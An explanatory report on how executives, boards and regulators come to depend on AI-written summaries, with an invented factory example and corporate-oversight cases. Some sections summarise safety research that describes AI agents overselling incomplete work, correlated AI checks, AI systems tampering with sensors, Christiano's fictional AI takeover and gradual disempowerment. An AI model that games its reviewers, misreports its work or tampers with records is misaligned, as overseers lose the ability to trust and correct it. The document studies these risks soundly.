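# Decision-makers' dependence on AI-written reports, summaries and dashboards

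## How reports reach decision-makers, and what changes when AI writes them

Executives, company directors, regulators and government officials make most of their decisions from reports. Someone below them reads the source record (the original document, transcript, dataset or observation) and writes a shorter account of it. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now write that account in seconds. Governments have built their own tools for this. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an overview by the German and Swiss research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, lists Redbox in Britain (since wound down) and GovGPT in Switzerland, and mentions in-house functions that format material as a Cabinet note.

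A minister or director depends on a summary when they act on it and have no practical way, or no habit, of checking it against the source record. Decision-makers already depended on staff-written summaries before AI. It remains an open question whether AI-written summaries lose different information from staff-written ones, whether readers notice, and at what point overseeing an institution becomes overseeing an AI's account of it.

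### One fact on its way to a board

In an invented example, a company runs forty factories, and a metal-stamping press in one of them has a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that should stop the press when a hand crosses them. At 2.40 one Tuesday morning in September, an operator's sleeve crosses the beams and the press keeps coming down. The operator pulls back in time, and two people see it happen.

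The night technician types into the maintenance log, "Light curtain on press 4 didn't stop the ram, sleeve in the beam, reset it, fine on five retests, think it's the relay, same as March, no spare in stock, press back on." The entry already leaves out how close the hand came to the ram, which both witnesses know. But it keeps the doubt ("think"), the history ("same as March") and the awkward fact that the press is running with a suspect part.

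On Friday the plant's safety engineer writes the weekly staff report, with three lines on Press 4: one light-curtain fault, probably the relay, second this year; spare on order; press in service. This is a decent summary. The engineer has left out the sleeve and the five retests and changed "think" to the slightly firmer "probably", but a reader who knows presses would still stop at "second this year".

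At head office, an AI tool condenses the month's reports from all forty factories into a two-page summary for the operations director. Press 4 is covered in one sentence about minor equipment faults at three sites, including a press sensor, with parts on order. None of the weekly reports used the word "minor". The summary also omits the repetition in those reports and the fact that the press is still running.

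The directors see even less. Their board pack, the papers management sends them before a meeting, opens with a one-page dashboard of indicators. The safety indicator is green because it counts injuries, and there were none. A proposal to add a weekend shift at the same factory appears forty pages later, and the board approves it.

Nobody lied, and most of the cuts were sensible, since a board that read forty maintenance logs would have no time for anything else. AI was also not responsible for all of them. The engineer left out the sleeve, and an ordinary formula turned the light green. But the directors needed to know that a guard had failed twice on a press that was about to run longer hours. That fact was in the log and the weekly report, but not in anything they read.

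### How a language model writes a summary

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a model generates text from a prompt, which combines the user's material and instruction. Here, the prompt is the forty factories' reports and a request to summarise them for the operations director. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again on the longer text. In symbols, each new token w<sub>i</sub> comes from the distribution P(w<sub>i</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>i−1</sub>), where the tokens to the right of the bar are the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

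The weekly report on press 4 influences those probabilities, usually strongly, which is why the method works. But the basic loop has no step that checks a finished sentence against the report. A developer can add one later, but how well it works has to be assessed separately.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text; later stages train it to follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin note that the training methods they describe have no way to enforce that the resulting text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining shows the model fluent text without labels for true and false. According to the paper, spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern and can't be inferred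 from any amount of text about other pets. Similarly, a model can't infer from text about other deliveries whether the spare relay arrived on Thursday.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, puts the comparison in mathematical terms. If the model's own probabilities are used to sort statements into valid and invalid, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least twice the share of statements sorted wrongly, leaving aside correction terms that are often small. Writing something valid is in that sense harder than recognising it. The errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of language. The argument does not depend on the model writing word by word, so "it's only autocomplete" is a poor explanation of them. The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining and does not predict the error rate of a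 finished product.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models for the errors that persist later in training. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that says "I don't know". OpenAI does not consider these errors inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. In a summary, the model could write "the plant's report gives no delivery date for the relay". A careful analyst writes sentences like that, though they read less smoothly than a date would.

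All this applies less to summarising than to answering a quiz, because the model has the source in its prompt and doesn't have to recall it. The danger is probably greatest where the record is incomplete or ambiguous but a summary would normally include an ending.

Fluency is the part of report writing that training gets right most easily, and it is almost no evidence of how well the rest was done. When human staff wrote the reports, it was some evidence, because the author of a well-ordered paper had usually spent a few hours with the material. Readers may still make that inference. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people mistake polished style for reliability, especially because models tend to write in a confident tone by default.

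### Fabrication, distortion, omission and faithfulness

A fabrication is a statement in a summary that nothing in the source record supports. "Technicians fitted a new relay on Thursday" is a fabrication if the record contains no evidence of it, even if technicians did fit the relay that day. Researchers use the more common term, hallucination, more broadly for any plausible falsehood from a model, including one that contradicts the prompt (Kalai and colleagues give the example of miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK) or the outside world.

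A distortion has a basis in the record but changes its strength, scope, tone or meaning. "The relay failed" is a distortion of "think it's the relay". People produce distortions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a consultation in which "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in a clinician-written reference note. The error categories in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying mistakes in summaries of conversations, include exaggeration, a question reported as a statement, and a speaker's claim reported as fact. A summary can also distort the record when every sentence is accurate, by giving the good news a page and the bad news a line. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), on financial analysis, treats this reweighting as a distinct problem and adds that distortion can accumulate when AI rewrites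 a text repeatedly. The press 4 sentence had been through only one AI rewrite, but in many offices it would have been through several.

An omission is something in the source record that the reader needed for a decision but the summary left out. The head-office summary omitted the March failure, for example. The definition depends on the reader's needs because every summary is meant to leave out nearly everything. A board can do without the relay's part number, but leaving it out is a serious problem for whoever orders spares. Counting omissions therefore takes more than comparing the summary with its source. It also requires judging what the reader had to decide, and people can reasonably differ on that.

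Faithfulness is the degree to which the source record supports everything in a summary. It does not guarantee quality, though it is easy to assume that it does. "Press 4 had a light-curtain fault and a spare part is on order" is faithful but would not have helped the board. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a paper on summarising long documents that mix text and tables, uses the term "grounded omission" for text that the source supports but that leaves out the claims that matter. A faithful summary also inherits the mistakes in its source. If the technician is wrong about the relay, the summary will be wrong too, unless it attributes the guess to the technician.

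### Automation bias

Automation bias is a reader's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes discounting information that contradicts the output.

It takes two forms. A director who reads that technicians fitted a new relay, and approves the weekend shift on that basis, has acted on a wrong output. A director who sees a green light and asks nothing about the presses has missed what the output left out. The psychologist Linda Skitka, whose group studied the problem with NASA, called the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Skitka, in *Automation*, defines the second as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. (An omission error is therefore something a reader commits, while an omission is a gap in a text. The one often follows from the other.)

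The term "automation bias" came from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes pilots using automated cues as a substitute for vigilantly seeking information. Human-factors researchers had worried since the early 1980s that automation leaves people with the dull task of monitoring and too little practice for rare emergencies. Skitka also studied control rooms, using a written scenario about a nuclear power plant. In her main simulation, students tracked a target, a map and four gauges while an automated aid announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave no alert for six out of a hundred events and a wrong instruction for six more. The gauges were always accurate, and the experimenters had told the students so.

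Skitka's students could check the gauge on the same screen, whereas the directors would have to consult a maintenance log in another city. Despite this difference, automation bias now comes up in discussions of government. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2025 paper on policymaking by Medaglia, which describes how both forms could occur in policy evaluation. An evaluator may accept an AI's findings over contrary local knowledge, or may stop looking for problems on the assumption that the system must be right.

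### Delegation and dependence

Every large organisation delegates its reading, because head office could not function if it had to read everything. A plant's safety engineer, for example, decides what head office needs to know and passes conclusions upward without the evidence and doubts behind them, which the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. But a director can phone the engineer to ask whether a press fault was the first, and get an answer from someone who has read the log and whose job depends on reading it properly. If the director asks an AI tool instead, the answer may or may not be based on the log.

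Three tests help to tell delegation from dependence. They are a matter of degree, and a reader can pass one and fail another.

One test of dependence is whether the reader ever opens the source record. The bar is deliberately low, because a director who checks even five log entries a year, or has an auditor do it, keeps some independent sense of how the summaries compare with the logs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people click through to sources, since heavy reliance with little verification may be a sign of trouble even when nothing has yet gone wrong. They also distinguish overreliance, a single failure of judgement, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system's judgement replace one's own, which this test is meant to detect.

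If each factory's log has 200 entries a month, forty factories produce 8,000, and no director will read them all in the week before a meeting. Directors don't need to if the report has source links, which lead from a statement to the passage it rests on. With a link, a director would take two minutes to trace the phrase about a press sensor to the weekly report and find the words "second this year". Urging directors to be more careful doesn't help if they have no link or aren't allowed to open the plant's files.

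A common safeguard is to have an AI model compare the summary with its source and flag problems. If the checker is the same model that wrote the summary, or a close relative, it may make the same mistake for the same reason, which is called a correlated error. Fox and colleagues point out that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the summary contains no text for the checker to examine. They propose listing the facts in the source first and then looking for each one in the summary. That would put the March failure on the list, but choosing which facts to list still requires judging what matters to the decision.

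Many boards failed the first two tests long before language models. AI most directly changes the third, since a human reviewer who only approves the text adds very little. AlgorithmWatch observes that an official who skims an AI's answer and signs it off technically satisfies a rule requiring a "human in the loop". It also observes that British guidance that officials should validate AI outputs rests on the assumption that they can identify what the AI contributed.

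### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the whole path from event to decision. Theory gives reasons to expect information to be lost at particular steps, but not how much. Court cases and inquiries about boards and regulators that relied on management's reports show the harm this dependence has done, but human staff wrote most of those reports. Surveys can establish how many decision-makers admit to using AI summaries, but they are less reliable on whether decision-makers check them, because respondents are describing their own diligence.

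Researchers who compare AI summaries, figures and dashboards with their sources can count errors precisely, but the count cannot show whether anyone was misled. Experiments can test how readers respond and isolate cause and effect, but their participants may, like Skitka's students, have little at stake. Comparing a report with its source is cleaner than usual for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and then describe what they did, because there is often a log of their actions to check the description against.

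Evaluations of AI tools in government come from real offices, but an official's estimate of the minutes saved is poor evidence that a summary was right. Incident reports show that an error can reach senior officials, as in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the errors that went unnoticed or the reports that were sound. Comparisons with human staff provide the baseline that any error rate for AI needs, since people also leave things out, as the engineer at press 4 did. Tests of source links can show whether a design gets people to open the record, at least when they are being observed.

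## Theory: how summarising can cut overseers off from the facts

### Uncertainty absorption and the power of the writer

The oldest theory of this problem is uncertainty absorption, from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). The safety engineer at press 4 absorbed some uncertainty by writing "probably the relay" and leaving out the five retests.

That omission gave the engineer some power over the operations director. A light curtain that fails once and then works five times in a row might have a loose wire rather than a bad relay. The director could raise that possibility after hearing about the retests. With only "probably the relay" to go on, the director can accept the diagnosis, reject it on instinct or phone the plant. Most directors will accept it, so in practice the engineer decides what was wrong with the press, perhaps without wanting that power or even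 noticing it.

The writer of a summary also determines which questions get asked, since nobody asks about a repeat fault that no report mentions. A risk communication guide from the US National Academies lists as a psychological principle that people can't readily detect omissions in the evidence they receive.

Experts can have respectable reasons for leaving their doubts out of a report. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes some who feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would be more precise than their knowledge allows. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. Language models tend to sound confident by default, so doubt can disappear from what they write without anyone having decided to leave it out.

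An obvious objection is that hierarchies have always relied on summaries. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, a report for the US Army, held that an organisation's "information environment", the representation of the world that reaches its decision-makers, determines their choices. Fulk and Mani, in *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships*, treat the distortion of messages that human subordinates send upward as an important problem in organisations. So even before AI, directors oversaw factories only through other people's accounts, some of which were wrong.

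Overseers had no direct link to the facts before AI, so AI can't have cut one, but it may still remove some of what used to correct the accounts they received. If forty safety engineers each report on a plant, they will disagree about what is trivial, so a fault that one leaves out another will put at the top of the page. They also talk to each other, and occasionally one complains directly to head office. A single model that condenses all forty reports applies roughly the same standard of what is trivial to every plant. That could be an improvement if the standard is better than the average engineer's, but any mistake in it will affect the summaries of all forty plants.

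### Losing a caveat one layer at a time

Suppose a board would decide differently if it knew about a certain caveat, and each layer of summarising keeps that caveat with probability 0.8. With three layers (say a weekly report, a head-office summary and a board paper), the caveat reaches the board with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

If each of three layers of summary keeps 80% of the decisive caveats it receives, the board still misses about half of them. For the board to receive 90%, each layer would have to keep about 97%, the cube root of 0.9. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and real omission rates have to be measured.

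The multiplication assumes that each layer keeps or drops a caveat independently. If one model wrote all three layers and always judged the same things trivial, any caveat that survived the first layer would survive the other two, and the board would get 80% of the caveats instead of 51%. That is better on average, but the missing 20% would be the same kind of caveat every month, perhaps near misses without an injury. The directors would no longer see the occasional one that tells them such incidents happen.

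AI can also remove layers of reporting, which is probably the best argument for using it. A model can search a month's 8,000 log entries in minutes. Three layers that each keep 80% of the decisive caveats pass on about 51% of them, so a single summary made straight from the logs does better if it keeps 52%. A director could even ask the model directly whether any press guard has failed twice this year. This is a large gain if the answer comes with the log entries attached. Without them the answer is another summary, and in either case the director has to think of the question.

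### Two checks that make the same mistake

Suppose a writer misses 20% of the problems in a set of records, and a checker who goes through the same records also misses 20%. Out of 100 problems, the writer misses 20. If the checker's misses are independent of the writer's, the checker catches 16 of those and 4 get past both. If the writer and the checker are the same model and overlook the same things, the checker catches none, and all 20 get through. For a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the two sets of misses, the share that gets past both is

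m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 0.2, that comes to 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 1. In each case the board sees the same paperwork, which shows that someone or something has checked the summary. Estimating ρ requires examining a sample of the records in some other way.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work with the UK's AI Security Institute, apply similar reasoning to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They examine a plan under which AI agents would do more and more of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

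They imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each offering evidence that the new system is safe. If the papers are independent, the remaining risk looks very low. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave and the theory is wrong, they can all fail together. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten independent papers each had a 20% chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead about once in ten million cases. If they all depended on one theory with a 5% chance of being false, all ten would mislead in at least one case in twenty.

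Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions and biases, but argue that agents add to the correlation because they share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Agents also produce far more papers, which makes the hidden connections harder to find. An assessment can therefore be badly wrong even when every paper in it is sound when judged individually.

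### Errors that survive because reviewers approve them

The same paper also describes what could go wrong if no agent is scheming. It starts with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a system's behaviour after release. Developers train agents partly on human approval. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice and reward work when they miss its mistakes, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents already oversell incomplete work, but much of this overselling is still fairly easy to spot.

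Reviewers may also not think to look for some of the errors. In one of the paper's examples, an agent puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that.

A head office could produce the same effect without training a model. If the operations director prefers short, reassuring summaries and drops any tool that writes long ones that raise concerns, the tool that remains will be one whose omissions the director didn't notice.

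Readers can also become worse at overseeing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less skill and awareness its operator has left for when it fails. Someone who approves an agent's plans all day gets tired and begins to approve whatever reads well. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version will write more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easier to skim, which the reader will check even less closely.

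Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their evidence that skills decline includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, so their argument is more useful for deciding what to measure than as a finding. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That reply applies less well to a director who only reads summaries. But the director is worse off than the search-engine user in one respect, because a summary without source links leaves the director with no results to look at.

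### When the record itself is false

In the cases so far, a director who opened the maintenance log would still find the March failure. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what happens when the underlying evidence is also false.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery, and part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a proposed series of actions. People judge the predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that would lead to good-looking footage. Such footage usually means the diamond is safe. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might produce equally good footage by replacing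 the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

More cameras would help, and the paper supports using many. But it expresses doubt that they would be enough against a sophisticated system, and describes needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system as dangerous. Its preferred remedy is to ask the AI. A predictor that correctly forecasts doctored footage must in some sense contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room. Developers could train an extra component, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions about the diamond. The training questions would have to come from simple cases in which people already know the answer.

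Two different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms, while the human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. They agree on simple cases, so it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If the people who wrote the training answers made a mistake, training would favour the simulator, because its answer would contain the same mistake.

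A briefing tool that worked like the human simulator would give directors the conclusions a sensible person would draw from the reports they already had. Its briefings would be only as accurate as those reports, so it would not help directors when the reports were wrong.

The SmartVault example works even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. The search picks the tampering plan because people would like the footage, and the questions for the reporter are about the state of the room, not the AI's honesty. The system must, however, be able to act on its own sensors. A summarising tool at head office can't do that, but a system that both ran the presses and wrote the maintenance log might. Christiano and colleagues call the example a simplified caricature and look for training methods that work even in the worst case. The example shows that a sensible training method could fail, but not how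 likely that is.

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had written a short piece of fiction about a whole society in this position. Machine-learning systems run the factories, write the audits and advise the investors. People can no longer judge the systems' decisions, so they judge the results. The first failures are ordinary. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report without any real revenue. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have revealed that they let the enemy take a city.

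In this scenario, people respond sensibly by penalising reports that later turn out to be false, adding independent sensors and auditing the auditors. These fixes work for a long time, but they also select for systems that make sure nothing will look wrong next year. Chief executives still sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. An investigator can use an AI auditor that finds no problem, or a more suspicious one that always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. Eventually machines seize the sensors and data centres, and the reports still look perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

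In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a best guess, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. The AI systems in the main version keep pursuing what people rewarded, which was making things look good, and have no secret goal of their own. He also mentions variants in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power later.

### Whether events correct false reports

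Events eventually contradict many false reports. A company that reports revenue it doesn't have will at some point fail to pay its staff, and much of the middle of Christiano's story consists of corrections like that. Bowkis and colleagues accept the general point and give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, but physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity. They add that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

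It also works only if people can tolerate the event that exposes the error. At press 4, that event could be a crushed hand. For an over-optimistic safety assessment, it could be the release of a dangerous AI system. The objection is therefore strong for cash, sales and anything else where errors show up within months, but weak for rare disasters and irreversible decisions.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline in which there may be no false report for events to contradict. They argue that states serve people partly because they depend on them. Besides the control that elections provide, officials, soldiers and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate or use their discretion, which gives governments a reason to look after them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and can be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most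 of the administration and generated most of the tax revenue, other states could also become less responsive.

In the milder version of this future, ministers still take the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. People can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for a person to review without relying on still more AI. Oversight boards continue to meet but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy. Crime and petty corruption may fall while tax revenue rises and public services improve.

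Kulveit and colleagues say that none of this requires a deliberate scheme by AI systems, because competition between states and the attraction of cheaper administration would be enough. Their argument is less alarming to someone who thinks that elections, rather than dependence on staff and taxpayers, mainly keep today's states responsive. It is also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in forming policy, but concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

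### From overseeing an institution to overseeing a representation

Put together, these arguments describe a path that an institution could follow one reasonable decision at a time:

1. Writers pass on conclusions without the evidence. The directors read that parts are on order.
2. Readers become dependent on the summaries, which have been fine so far, and stop opening the record.
3. Approval starts to shape the reports. Developers train on readers' ratings, or managers drop the tools whose summaries they find tedious.
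4. The checks lose their independence. The internal auditor uses the same model, or reads the summary instead of the log.
5. AI writes the record as well. A maintenance agent makes the log entry, so a director who does open the log finds another AI account, and only the press and the people standing next to it could contradict it.
6. A system acts on the sensors or the records in ways that keep the reports good.

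Cost-cutting, habit and flawed training are enough to cause every step up to AI writing the record, without a deceptive AI. Tampering does require a system whose actions mislead people, though the SmartVault comes to mislead them by searching for footage they will like. A scheming AI could reach tampering faster and might skip several steps, but none of the main arguments depends on one.

The most natural place to draw the line is where AI starts writing the underlying records as well as the summaries. Until then, a director who makes the effort can check a summary against records that AI didn't write. After that, the records come from the same kind of source as the summary, so the director has to send someone to the factory to check the facts.

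Each version predicts something different for the person doing the overseeing.

| Version | What the overseer would probably see |
|---|---|
| Caveats lost over several layers | Tidy reports, and now and then a nasty surprise that was in the log all along |
| Writer and checker share a model | Clean checks, with failures that cluster in one category |
| Misleading safety assessments (Bowkis and colleagues) | A large body of evidence that agrees with itself and survives human review |
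| Declining overseers (Mitchell and colleagues) | Quicker approvals, fewer disagreements and summaries that get easier to read |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Better services and statistics, and decisions that officials can't explain without asking an AI |
| The SmartVault (Christiano and colleagues) | Exactly what they would see if the diamond were safe |
| Christiano's fictional society | Years of problems found and fixed, then no reports of trouble |

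The hardest case is one where nothing looks wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The observations are identical in both, so a reporter that imitates human judgement gives the same answers, and reading those answers more carefully would not reveal the theft.

Even without tampering, an ordinary dashboard can come close to cutting overseers off from the facts. Suppose 10% of factories have a failing press guard. The injury-based safety indicator is green in 98% of months at factories with sound guards and in 95% of months at factories with a failing one. A director who sees a green indicator should lower the estimated chance of a failing guard from 10% to only about 9.7%. If the indicator were equally likely to be green in both cases, the estimate shouldn't change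 at all.

These theories predict what people would find if they checked the equipment directly instead of relying on reports, though they can look impossible to refute because a well-run company would also have a dashboard showing few problems. To test the prediction, someone could pick twenty presses at random, put a test rod through the light curtain on each and count how many fail to stop. If the reports are sound, the count should roughly match what they show.

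## The record of boards and regulators that relied on management's reports

Investigators have compared what an overseer read with what people in the organisation knew in several well-documented cases, usually because something had gone badly wrong. People wrote all the reports, so these cases show how a warning can get lost even when AI isn't involved.

### Where the warnings went

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent the next week estimating the damage. One slide in their briefing had the reassuring title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Small type at the bottom of the slide gave the foam's estimated volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces used in those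 tests. By that estimate, the foam that hit the wing was about 640 times larger than the test pieces.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted the slide in its 2003 report with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of information. Tufte noted that "conservatism" described the model the engineers had used, though a hurried reader would take it as good news about the wing. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, one of which described the 640-fold gap.

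The managers in charge of the mission received less information than the slide contained. A colleague who had attended the briefing gave them a short spoken summary that left out the main uncertainties, and told them there was no safety-of-flight issue so far. Managers had also dropped the engineers' requests for photographs of the wing in orbit, which could have shown whether it was damaged. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

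Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, information about a change to its flight-control software reached some of the agency's staff but apparently not others who needed it. The FAA lets employees of the manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically by moving part of the tail. Boeing first limited that movement to 0.6 degrees and in 2016 raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general they had not known.

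Other information never left Boeing. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. The FAA had delegated part of the checking as well as the reporting, so the people best placed to correct Boeing's account were its own employees. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

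Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had no arrangement for telling its board about food-safety problems. Inspectors had found problems at its plants for years, and by 2014 management had laboratory tests showing listeria, a dangerous bacterium. A shareholder who later sued alleged that the board's minutes showed no sign that directors heard about these reports, though management had passed on some favourable results. In early 2015 state health officials found listeria in products they had sampled themselves. Three people died in the outbreak, and Blue Bell recalled all its products.

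In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Blue Bell's directors argued in their defence that the company had sanitation manuals, audits and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that these showed what management did about food safety, but not whether the board had made any effort to monitor it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It allowed the claim to proceed on the shareholder's allegations, but the parties settled in 2020 before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

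### The duty to read and the right to rely

Blue Bell's directors had too few reports, but the directors of Centro, an Australian shopping-centre group, had plenty and still missed an error in one of them. Centro's 2007 accounts, which management prepared, classed roughly A$2 billion of debt due within a year as long-term debt. The auditors missed the mistake, and the directors then approved the accounts. The error emerged after the credit crunch left Centro struggling to refinance those loans.

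The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued the directors. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Justice John Middleton held that they had breached their duties. They knew from other board papers that large loans were falling due, so careful reading would have been enough to make them question the figures. The directors blamed the volume and complexity of their papers, but Middleton held that a board can control the information it receives. Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales quotes the standard from that case in the lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Directors need not have infinite knowledge, but they must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information available to them, understand it, and enquire further when the information calls for it.

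Australian law generally lets directors rely on management's information without verifying it, unless they know of facts that should make them doubt it or would know of them if they took ordinary care. They have to investigate anything that makes them suspicious or would make a prudent director suspicious. They also can't let management's advice replace their own examination of important matters that are the board's job, such as approving the accounts at Centro.

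Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar protection in section 141(e) of its corporation law. It covers directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers good-faith reliance on reports from anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. Directors need a report to rely on, however, and Blue Bell's board had hardly any on food safety.

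An AI tool does not clearly fit any category on that list. It is not an officer or an employee, and the provision about outside experts refers to a "person". It is more natural to argue that the director relied on the officer who used the tool and put their name to the result than to argue that an AI summary in the company's files is one of its records. The second argument would let a director turn almost any text into a protected source by saving it.

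Bell finds the same difficulty in the Australian provisions. Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI tool is none of these. The law also presumes that a director's reliance on information was reasonable if it came from, for example, an employee whom the director had good grounds to think competent. If that employee used AI, Bell suggests, the director may also need good grounds to think the employee competent to use it responsibly. The director must also have assessed the information independently, and Bell asks how anyone could do that when neither the data nor the reasoning behind an AI's answer can be known.

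The business judgment rule also protects directors who make a decision in good faith after informing themselves. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use the rule, because it requires the director to have made a judgement. A director outside these protections has not necessarily broken the law, but would have to defend the decision without them. Bell was speaking in a lecture and deliberately left many of the questions open because they might come before the court.

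Some legal scholars worry about the opposite failure, in which a board makes too little use of AI. Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, thinks courts may come to ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have improved its information. Bell thinks it may be too prescriptive to require boards to consult the whole "universe" of digital information, and would have them ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. He suggests that boards require management to disclose when it used AI in a board report, what checks it did and whether it considers the result reliable. This would help directors decide how much to trust the report, though they would again be relying on management's assurance.

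### Star Entertainment

Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court applied the same judge-made rules in *ASIC v Bekier*, the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. ASIC had sued eleven directors and executives of Star Entertainment, which ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland, and two of them settled. On 5 March 2026 Justice Lee found that Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the former general counsel and company secretary, had breached their duty of care and diligence. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the business.

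Much of the case concerned Suncity, Star's largest junket (a business that brings wealthy gamblers to casinos). Its turnover at Star rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Suncity had its own gaming room in Sydney, Salon 95.

According to Lee (2026) in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, by 16 May 2018 Bekier had the contents of an email about Suncity's conduct in Salon 95, which would have alarmed a reasonable director. On 10 July he received a full report from the accounting firm KPMG on Star's controls against money laundering. KPMG had found, among other things, that Star did not ask where junket operators' wealth and funds came from.

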